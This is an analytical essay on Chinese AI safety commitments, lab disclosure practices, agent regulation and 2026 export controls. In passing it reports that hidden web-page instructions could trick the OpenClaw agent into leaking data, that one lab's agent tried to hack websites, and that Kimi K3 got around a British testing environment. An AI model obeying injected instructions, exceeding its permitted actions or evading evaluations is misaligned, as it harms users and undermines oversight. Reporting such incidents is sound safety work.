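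AI Frontiers reported that DeepSeek was conspicuously absent from this second round. There is little evidence, however, that China's most famous lab had backed out of its promises within eight months. A reader replied below the article that the 2025 text was a plan for future work which companies had not yet signed, and that DeepSeek had just disclosed how it was carrying out the original commitments. Concordia AI's account fits this reply fairly well. It describes a new website on which five companies joined the original 17, which included DeepSeek. DeepSeek may have had reservations about the new text, or there may have been nothing to sign.

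The five newcomers were the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the network equipment company ZTE, and the cybersecurity firms Sangfor and QiAnXin. None of them is a frontier lab, and Moonshot still had not joined. The website also summarised 43 practices that companies use to carry out the commitments. Concordia AI found these too generic to show much about what any particular company does.

### The 2026 round on agents

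AI Safety in China reports that 13 Chinese companies signed a new round of commitments in early February 2026, again under the alliance's leadership. These covered only the safety of AI agents, and no 2026 renewal of the general commitments is publicly known. Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026) describes a private discussion of critical infrastructure that CnAISDA organised at that year's World AI Conference.

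Officials soon acted on agents. On 5 February an MIIT database of software flaws carried a warning about OpenClaw, an agent program spreading rapidly in China. In March the national cybersecurity emergency team explained that instructions hidden in a web page could trick OpenClaw into leaking data. TC260 made agents a priority for new standards in April, and the CAC and other agencies issued their guidelines in May.

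The companies made their commitments in February and the guidelines followed in May, as we would expect if the commitments had served as a model. But OpenClaw gave regulators a separate, urgent reason to act, and the alliance had been working on agent safety before the program became popular. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to find wording from the commitments in the guidelines.

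Technicians at some labs had been working on agent safety for months before the CAC's guidelines came out, according to *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs* in the newsletter China Chatbot. The newsletter's writer visited DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax and several other companies in May 2026. One developer told him that the main difficulty was stopping an agent from hacking websites. The developer's team had written its own safety framework, drawing partly on the work of METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models. The writer acknowledges that the people he met wanted to make a good impression, but that would not explain why a developer admitted that the team's agent tried to hack websites.

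He also heard that the CAC was taking a fairly hands-off approach so that the industry could develop. If so, engineers were dealing with agents mainly because the agents caused them trouble, not because they feared a rule. Such practical work can later help regulators, who need to know which precautions are feasible.

### How often labs publish safety results

SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, has made the widest count of what Chinese labs disclose. It reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, gives the main figures. The second and third rows of the table are calculated from these figures by subtraction.

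| What SemiAnalysis found | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A safety result for that model, available by launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| A safety result for that model, available only later | 22 | 2.6% |
| Some safety disclosure, but no result for that model | 13 | 1.5% |
| No safety disclosure | 813 | 94.9% |

The nine developers were Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax and StepFun, a lab in Shanghai. All except Moonshot and StepFun had signed the 2024 commitments. ByteDance signed through its cloud business.

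These numbers could mislead because they measure only what labs publish, and a lab can test a model without telling the public. Companies that file a chatbot with the authorities submit a safety assessment, but regulators don't publish it. CAICT also tests models and usually withholds their names. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) describes a round from July 2025 in which CAICT tested two models from DeepSeek, nine from Alibaba and four from Zhipu. It rated two of the 15 as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as controllable. CAICT and the developers know which model received which rating, but outsiders who don't know this learn little about whether a particular model is safe to use.

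Counting releases also gives a minor model as much weight as a flagship. If a lab publishes thorough tests of its best model and nothing about nine small variants, it scores 10 percent, even if almost everyone uses that one. Alibaba has released many models, so its reporting practices may account for much of the total.

Another problem is that the period begins more than three years before the companies made their promises, but that alone can't explain the low share of releases with published results. If half of the 857 releases had come before December 2024 and none of those had a published result, the share for the rest would still be only about 7 percent.

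The count does not directly measure whether companies kept their commitments. They promised to test models before release and to inform the public about potential risks, but not to publish test results. A company could run its red-team exercises in private, add a paragraph about risks to its terms of service, and claim to have complied, and nobody outside could check. Of the 813 releases with no safety disclosure at all, those made after the signing are harder to defend, because the companies had promised to tell the public about risks in some form.

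Other evidence suggests that Chinese labs do less than they have promised. AI Frontiers wrote in October 2025 that no Chinese signatory of the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, though it also called compliance patchy elsewhere. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, claims that no leading Chinese company has published a safety policy and that DeepSeek released its V3.2 model openly without documented safety testing.

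Several people told Asia Society contributors in July 2026 that American chip restrictions leave Chinese developers with fewer resources for testing, and that a lab short of computing power is more likely to cut corners. This may explain why labs skip expensive tests, but it doesn't justify not disclosing tests they have already run.

### Moonshot's missing data

Moonshot never signed the general commitments, but it has given up more performance for safety than almost any other Chinese lab. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training data to limit misuse. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent.

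Removing attack material from training data suits a model that anyone can download. A user can retrain such a model to stop refusing dangerous requests, but it still can't easily explain what it never learned unless the user finds that material and teaches it to the model. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in early November, so this protection matters more than it would if the model had stayed on the company's servers.

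The effect was modest, though, and the new model is still much better at hacking than the previous one, which scored 33 percent on the same test. With the removal, the score rose by 48 points instead of 57.5, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the increase.

Moonshot hasn't always seemed worried about such dangers. In May its technicians told the China Chatbot writer that AI safety research was "overrated", and that the company had little need to study superintelligence because it was short of computing power. They could believe this and still worry about criminals using Kimi to break into computers. Outside pressure may also have played a part. Kimi K3 had got around a British testing environment in August, and Asia Society noted press reports from July that Beijing was considering tighter controls on exporting advanced models. If Moonshot wants to keep releasing its models openly, it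 has a reason to show that it can limit the harm.

Other labs have taken smaller steps. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* lists a staged release of Zhipu's GLM-5.3 in September 2026 and a new safety department at ByteDance in October. If officials later require either measure, its date will help show whether companies or regulators acted first.

### Shanghai AI Laboratory's evaluations

The Shanghai AI Laboratory has published much more about frontier risks than the commercial labs. In July 2025, it and Concordia AI released a framework for developers of general models. The framework covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, manipulation of people, AI research that escapes human supervision, deception, self-replication and collusion between AI systems. It uses red lines that a model should not cross and early warning indicators that show when a model is getting close to them.

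The laboratory then tested 18 leading Chinese and foreign models against these limits and published a technical report. AI Frontiers notes that the laboratory used evaluation software from Britain's AI Security Institute, and that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saw its work as converging with American and British practice. The laboratory had defined in advance how much danger is unacceptable, which the Seoul signatories had promised to do and the Chinese commitments left out.

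This is a limited precedent for DeepSeek or Alibaba because the laboratory is a state-backed institution with less to lose from a delayed release. Companies might also hesitate to give it early access to their models because it builds competing ones. Asia Society found little public evidence that the laboratory can legally demand access to other developers' models before release, or that its findings automatically affect whether regulators approve a model.

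Foreign influence is strong in this field too. *Nathan Goes to China*, the Cognitive Revolution podcast's account of a 2026 visit, describes Chinese researchers presenting their work and crediting METR, Britain's institute and other Western groups as inspiration. It also cites a Concordia AI database in which Chinese safety papers rose from a couple a month in 2023 to 50 or 60 a month by mid-2026. Many people in China now know how to test for frontier risks, so it is becoming harder for companies that don't test to blame a shortage of expertise.

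### From promises to duties

Officials could make the labs' promises compulsory with few new procedures. CAICT already invites companies to register models for testing each year, and it planned to issue certificates and publicise results after its 2026 round. A regulator could require such a certificate before a model is released. The LessWrong post argues that requiring labs to publish and follow safety policies would serve the Party's stated goals for AI, and that the government already has the legal tools to impose this requirement.

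According to ChinAI's summary of an interview with the law professor Zhang Linghan, China does not currently require regular red-teaming of frontier models and relies mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government".

The NDRC promised to make incident disclosure compulsory less than a month after Reuters reported the SemiAnalysis count. The timing is weak evidence that officials had lost patience with voluntary disclosure, because SemiAnalysis had counted test results, which the NDRC's promise did not mention. An official document that cited companies' poor record on their own commitments would be much better evidence.

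Binding law may not improve safety as much as its supporters hope. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* gave failing grades to the American company xAI, the French company Mistral and DeepSeek. Mistral came last, even though the European Union is a leader in AI safety regulation.

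## Why the state listens more at some times than at others

In 2023 Chinese officials rewrote a strict draft rule on generative AI, mostly in the industry's favor. Two years earlier they had fined Alibaba $2.8 billion and investigated the ride-hailing company Didi, although both companies were well connected. Companies may have argued better in 2023. Ministries may also have used the companies' arguments in disputes with one another, or China's leaders may have eased the rules because they were worried about the economy and about falling behind the United States.

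### Persuasion, rivalry and confidence

The persuasion explanation assumes that officials know less than companies about what a model can do and what a requirement will cost, and that they will change a rule when someone shows them a problem with it. If so, companies that meet officials often and can pay for lawyers and policy staff should win more concessions, because they have more chances to point out problems. A lab whose founder has just met the premier should win more than it did the year before, and more than a lab whose founder was not invited.

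According to the rivalry explanation, ministries have different priorities, so when several have to sign a rule, each needs arguments that will persuade the others. A letter from a lab or an article by a law professor can provide one. A company's influence then depends less on its resources than on whether a ministry can use its complaint. If so, drafts should change more when they have more co-issuers, and Brussee found a weak correlation of this kind.

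Outsiders have the smallest role in the confidence explanation. China's leaders want both control and growth, and strict rules often increase control at the expense of growth. When they think that China is behind or that the economy is weak, they put more weight on growth and accept looser rules. When they feel secure, they are more willing to slow companies down. If this explanation is right, the rules should depend on the leaders' judgement, regardless of who lobbies. Companies should benefit from a loose period even if they don't lobby, and even good arguments for looser rules should fail in a strict one.

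All of this can be true of the same rule. Worried leaders may tell ministries to support growth, MIIT may look for evidence that a clause is harmful, and a lab may provide it. The most useful cases lack one of these elements, such as when companies have plenty of access but leaders feel no need to please those companies.

### Four eras of AI policy

Singer and Sheehan made the fullest case for the confidence explanation in a July 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. They argue that Chinese AI policy has swung between growth and control since 2017, and divide the period into four eras.

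| Era | China's position in AI, as its leaders saw it | Economy | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Go-Go", 2017 to early 2020 | Behind but catching up | Growth of about 6.5 percent a year | Heavy investment and little regulation, led by the science ministry |
| "Crackdown", 2020 to late 2022 | Largely level, and ahead in some areas | Growth of 2.3 percent in 2020 and 8.4 percent in 2021 | Rules on algorithms and deep synthesis, led by the CAC |
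| "Catch-Up", late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind again | Growth of 3.1 percent in 2022 and 5.4 percent in 2023 | A softened rule on generative AI, and more power for the NDRC |
| "Crossroads", since early 2025 | Close to the front | Weak, with venture investment in AI start-ups down almost 50 percent in a year | Mixed |

The state turned to control in 2020 after several years of success. Chinese start-ups' share of the world's AI equity funding had risen from 11 percent in 2016 to 48 percent in 2017, and Chinese companies came to dominate the facial recognition market. Many in the Party believed China had largely caught up, according to Singer and Sheehan, so strict rules seemed to carry little risk.

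The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 ended that belief. The United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to China a month earlier, and China's youth unemployment reached 21.3 percent in June 2023. When the final rule on generative AI came out that July, the NDRC's signature came second, after the CAC's and ahead of five others. Chinese officials treat the order of signatures as one measure of a ministry's influence.

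DeepSeek's R1 model restored Chinese leaders' confidence in the country's technology in January 2025, but the economy stayed weak. Singer and Sheehan called this the first time since 2017 that technological confidence and economic growth had moved in opposite directions. They thought the government might impose more controls if the economy improved.

Past figures suggest that China's economic growth and its position in AI do not always rise and fall together. Between 2017 and 2020 China was behind in AI while its economy grew by about 6.5 percent a year, and policy was loose. In 2022 growth fell to 3.1 percent, but the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) still issued its strict deep synthesis rule that November, five days before ChatGPT appeared. In both cases policy followed the leaders' view of China's position in AI rather than the growth rate, so a stronger economy may not be enough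 to bring tighter rules.

It is also hard to know what the leaders believed. Singer and Sheehan cite market shares and research output, but they partly infer the leaders' confidence from the strictness of the rules, which is what they want to explain. Their evidence also covers only three turning points.

The April 2023 draft on generative AI is also hard to explain by confidence alone. It was strict even though ChatGPT had given the leaders good reason to worry, so their worry evidently wasn't enough to sway the drafters. Singer and Sheehan report that scholars held roundtables and published specific changes, and that large companies lobbied quietly. They single out Baidu, which had released a limited version of its chatbot a month before the draft. They explain this case by persuasion as well as confidence.

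### The crackdown of 2020–22

Access and resources did not give Alibaba, Ant Group and Didi enough influence to protect themselves from the state. Officials stopped Ant's stock market listing at the last minute, fined Alibaba for monopolistic practices, and opened a cybersecurity investigation into Didi immediately after it listed its shares in the United States. In some cases, state bodies took seats on technology companies' boards. Officials also wrecked the private tutoring industry, worth tens of billions of dollars.

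Didi is the best comparison because it had won concessions on the ride-hailing rule in 2016. Five years later it was bigger and richer, but neither its money nor its connections prevented the investigation. However, the subject of the dispute had also changed, from drivers and prices to data security and a foreign listing, on which the leadership was much less likely to compromise.

A company that lost may still have had influence, because it might have lost even more without its connections. Alibaba's fine, for example, could have been larger. The companies with the best access were also the biggest, and officials went after them partly because of their size. A proper test would compare companies of similar size with different access, and nobody seems to have done this. Still, the persuasion explanation predicts that companies with better access will win more concessions, and here the best-connected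 companies suffered some of the heaviest losses.

The confidence explanation is more convincing, though the confidence may not have come from AI. China's success in facial recognition can't have had much to do with closing tutoring companies. Singer and Sheehan also mention Xi's "common prosperity" campaign, which targeted the wealth of technology companies, and the Party's hundredth anniversary in 2021. Leaders who felt strong in general may have decided that they could safely punish rich companies, regardless of their views on algorithms.

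Defenders of the persuasion explanation can reply that companies lost the big decisions but kept their influence over technical detail. Tencent's phrase "deep synthesis" entered the title of a CAC draft in January 2022, in the middle of the crackdown. Drafters still needed to know how recommendation systems worked. Singer and Sheehan add that the CAC learned which requirements were technically feasible by dealing with AI companies.

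The reply is right about Tencent, but it leaves most of the argument intact. No company's expertise prevented the new rules, and they imposed heavier duties on Tencent than its researchers had recommended. Tencent's report dates from May 2020, six months before officials stopped Ant's listing, so the CAC may have picked up the phrase while relations were better. If influence over detail is enough to save the explanation, almost nothing could refute it, because every rule contains some detail that a company might have suggested.

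### A security minister's six risks

In 2026 the government both supported AI companies and tightened security. Premier Li called for large-scale commercial use of AI, and the NDRC promised sandboxes in its plans for an AI law. Cowhig (2026), who translates Chinese official texts, discusses the state security ministry's warnings alongside "AI Plus", the national strategy for spreading AI through the economy, government and everyday life.

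The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published his essay on AI in September in *China Cyberspace*, a journal that the CAC runs, according to the Ukrainian site InternetUA. The financial site JRJ reproduced his six risks at length:

- Hostile groups can cheaply mass-produce deepfakes, rumours and fake accounts to attack China's political system.
- New American models, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, make it much easier to find software flaws and break into critical infrastructure.
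- Foreign intelligence agencies can use AI to gather secrets, and careless Chinese users give sensitive data to foreign AI products.
- Some countries use national security as a pretext for technology controls and closed systems that hold others back.
- Opaque algorithms, poisoned data and unclear responsibility for automated decisions are overtaking existing law.
- AI is changing warfare in favour of whoever can perceive, judge and strike more precisely.

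Five of the six items on the list are mainly about foreign governments, hostile groups or war. The list has no separate item for losing control of an AI system, the danger that Andrew Yao and his colleagues stress. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that Chen wanted the government to quickly build a comprehensive system for controlling AI risks. Safety researchers could welcome such a system, but under Chen's priorities it would mostly target spies, hackers and propaganda.

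The essay does not fit the confidence explanation well. Chen presents China as exposed to American technology, and the explanation predicts that a government that feels behind will loosen its rules. A leader who fears that Chinese labs will fall behind does have a reason to let them work freely, but one who fears attack or theft has a reason to restrict who gets the technology, even if he thinks the labs are doing well. Singer and Sheehan's cycle barely accounts for the fear of attack or theft, though they did foresee that the balance could shift if geopolitical tensions grew.

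One minister's essay also does not show what the whole leadership thought. Chen runs the intelligence service, so we would expect him to emphasise spies. Economic ministries could respond to his fourth risk by arguing that China needs faster development to escape foreign controls.

### Export controls on AI technology

On 16 October, a month after Chen complained about other countries' technology controls, China's commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's list of prohibited and restricted exports. The prohibited exports would include systems that write and mutate malware, core technologies of models trained on sensitive national data, and agents that serve defence or critical infrastructure, according to the ministries and Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

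The draft's tests for large-model technology include 10²⁶ operations of training compute, two trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and a global top-ten ranking in certain assessments. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) relays a Reuters report that the draft doesn't name the rankings. A lab could therefore struggle to tell in advance whether a small but very good model is covered.

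The restrictions are narrower than they appear. The table shows how the ministries would treat restricted AI technology, based on the commerce ministry's explanation, which ifeng published in full.

| What the company does | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Sells access through an app, a website or an API (a connection that lets other software use the model) | Outside the controls on large-model technology |
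| Runs a lightweight version on users' devices | Outside the controls on large-model technology |
| Releases the technology as open source | Automatic licence, almost at once |
| Runs the model on its own cloud servers abroad | Possible automatic licence |
| Installs the model locally abroad in other ways | Inside the controls |

Officials consulted at least some labs before they published this draft. The ministry's spokesperson said that research institutes and industry bodies had assessed the controls beforehand and that officials had "fully" heard the main companies' suggestions. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a July Reuters report in The Straits Times, provides evidence from outside the ministry. It cites three people familiar with meetings held over the previous month. The commerce ministry led the meetings, NDRC officials attended, and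 the companies included Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. The report does not mention DeepSeek, Moonshot or MiniMax.

The July talks covered limits on the most advanced models, both closed and more open. The October draft largely avoided restricting the labs' main ways of reaching foreign customers. This change suits the companies, which had a chance to ask for it, but we don't know what they said, and officials were still discussing possibilities in July. The government also had its own reasons to limit the restrictions. Xi encouraged open-source AI in his July speech in Shanghai, and the ministry promised easier exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization. Either the companies persuaded officials or officials never meant to do much more.

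The companies do not seem to have settled every detail that mattered to them. EconoTimes, citing Reuters, reports that after the draft came out, researchers at major labs were still trying to find out whether it covered training or running models on foreign companies' servers. Labs that had shaped the text closely would probably have asked earlier, though the researchers may not have known what their government relations colleagues had discussed.

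At a roundtable in May, a group of legal experts proposed stricter rules for open models: a simple filing for basic tools, security reviews for more advanced ones, and a ban on public release or foreign use for the most sensitive frontier models. The draft also treats technologies differently according to their sensitivity, but it promises automatic licences for open-source releases, which is closer to the labs' interests than to the experts' advice.

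Public comments on the draft policy closed on 15 November, but one requirement took effect the day the draft appeared. Since then, companies have had to register certain transfers, including those already under way, according to the official notice that Xinhua published.

The controls reflect confidence as well as fear. A country restricts exports of a technology only when others want it. When China added battery manufacturing to the same list in July 2025, CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* took this as a sign that China believed it led the world in batteries. But two of Reuters' sources said Chinese officials were also deeply worried in 2026 that Washington might use Mythos against them. Confidence in Chinese models and fear of American ones both gave China reason to tighten export controls, while competition with American models was a reason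 to keep rules light for developers at home.

### Penalties for missing labels

The CAC's enforcement of its labelling rules has less to do with competition. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) describes stricter enforcement that year, with labelling as a main cause. The CAC penalised three ByteDance products, CapCut, Maoxiang and Dreamina AI, according to Agentic Phenomenology's *China AI · 2026-05-02* (2026). The commerce ministry invited ByteDance to discuss export controls in the same year, but this access evidently did not protect the company from the CAC.

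These penalties could support the confidence explanation, since they came after DeepSeek's success. Economic growth was not especially strong at the time. It was 4.5 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to a China Briefing headline, lower than in 2023. But officials have required labels on deceptive synthetic media since 2019, in both loose and strict periods. The leaders' confidence may have affected how harshly the CAC punished companies, but it did not create the labeling requirement. Companies had also had years to learn how to add labels, so the CAC could enforce the rule without slowing anyone's research.

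### What labs and the state need from each other

Labs need the state's permission to do business. A public chatbot has to go through the CAC's filing system, which added 238 generative AI services in 2024, up from 64 the year before. Because the CAC can delay a launch, it doesn't have to persuade companies that it is right, and they have a reason to keep their objections polite while a filing is under review.

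Labs also need computing power and money. Asia Society describes the shortage of computing power in 2026 as a "managed condition rather than a crisis", because labs have reorganised their work around it, but they still want more high-end chips. State-backed computing clusters could help. Private capital is harder to find than it was, and American rules limit US investment. The Chinese state also influences who may invest. Officials in Zhejiang province reportedly screen investors before they can meet DeepSeek's managers, and at the commerce ministry's meetings in 2026 officials raised the idea of restricting who can fund AI start-ups.

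Leaving China has become difficult for AI companies and their staff. Some DeepSeek employees have reportedly handed in their passports because they know things that could count as state secrets. In April 2026 the NDRC ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders. Three people told Reuters that officials were also investigating whether Manus and other start-ups that had moved abroad had broken export control law. Companies that can't leave China can't put pressure on the government by threatening to move, as businesses do in many countries.

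The state, in turn, needs the labs, because AI Plus depends on models that hospitals, factories and local governments can use. The north-eastern province of Liaoning, for example, wants an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan (about $14 billion) by 2027. Singer and Sheehan point out that no province can afford to train its own frontier model, but many can build on an open one from DeepSeek or Alibaba. Security officials also need the labs if China is to have its own counterpart to Mythos, as Zhou Hongyi of the cybersecurity company 360 has urged.

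The government and the labs depend on each other, but the labs depend more, because ministries could turn to other labs if one failed, while a Chinese lab has no alternative government. The labs would be very hard to replace as a group, but Xi's administration is wary of groups that form a common position. Their strongest protection may therefore be the government's wish for a successful industry, which officials can act on without hearing from any founder.

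In early 2025, DeepSeek's founder attended meetings with Li and Xi, and state-owned companies and local governments rushed to use its models. Within months, there were reports that investors were being screened and passports handed over. DeepSeek's access to the state and the state's control over it grew together because the state had realised the company was valuable. Under the persuasion explanation, we would instead expect a company whose access had just improved so much to have more freedom.

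### Which explanation fits which case

| Case | Explanation that fits best | What it doesn't explain |
|---|---|---|
| The term "deep synthesis" in a 2022 rule | Persuasion | Tencent didn't get lighter duties |
| The crackdown of 2020–22 | Confidence | Officials also attacked industries unrelated to AI |
| The generative AI rule of 2023 | Confidence, with help from persuasion and rivalry | The CAC's first draft was strict although China was behind |
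| The rule on human-like AI of April 2026 | Rivalry | The ban on virtual partners for minors became stricter |
| The draft export controls of October 2026 | Confidence combined with fear of attack | Labs kept their main routes to foreign customers |
| Penalties for missing labels in 2026 | None of the three | Officials have wanted labels since 2019 |

The entry for human-like AI is the least certain. If the confidence explanation were right, the final text should have been stricter after DeepSeek's success, but the CAC relaxed the requirements on training data and crisis calls. Four more agencies, including MIIT and the NDRC, signed the final rule, so rivalry between agencies is a reasonable guess. But the leaders may have remained worried about the United States despite R1, in which case the confidence explanation would fit. Because that explanation can fit either outcome, it is not worth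 much until someone measures confidence independently, for example from internal speeches written before a rule changed.

Persuasion best explains narrow technical decisions, while the leaders' confidence in China's position best explains large changes of direction. That confidence affects every company at once, so it can explain why 2023 was a better year for the industry than 2021, but not why the CAC used Tencent's name for a technology rather than someone else's.

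The final export control list will help test these explanations, which predict different changes. If labs are persuasive, the ministries should settle the question about foreign-owned servers in the labs' favour. If rivalry between ministries matters most, the text should be less strict if MIIT or the NDRC signs it. If the leaders' judgement matters most, the exemption for open-source releases should survive only while they think it helps China more than its rivals. A Chinese model as good at hacking as Mythos could change their minds, even if the labs attend many meetings.
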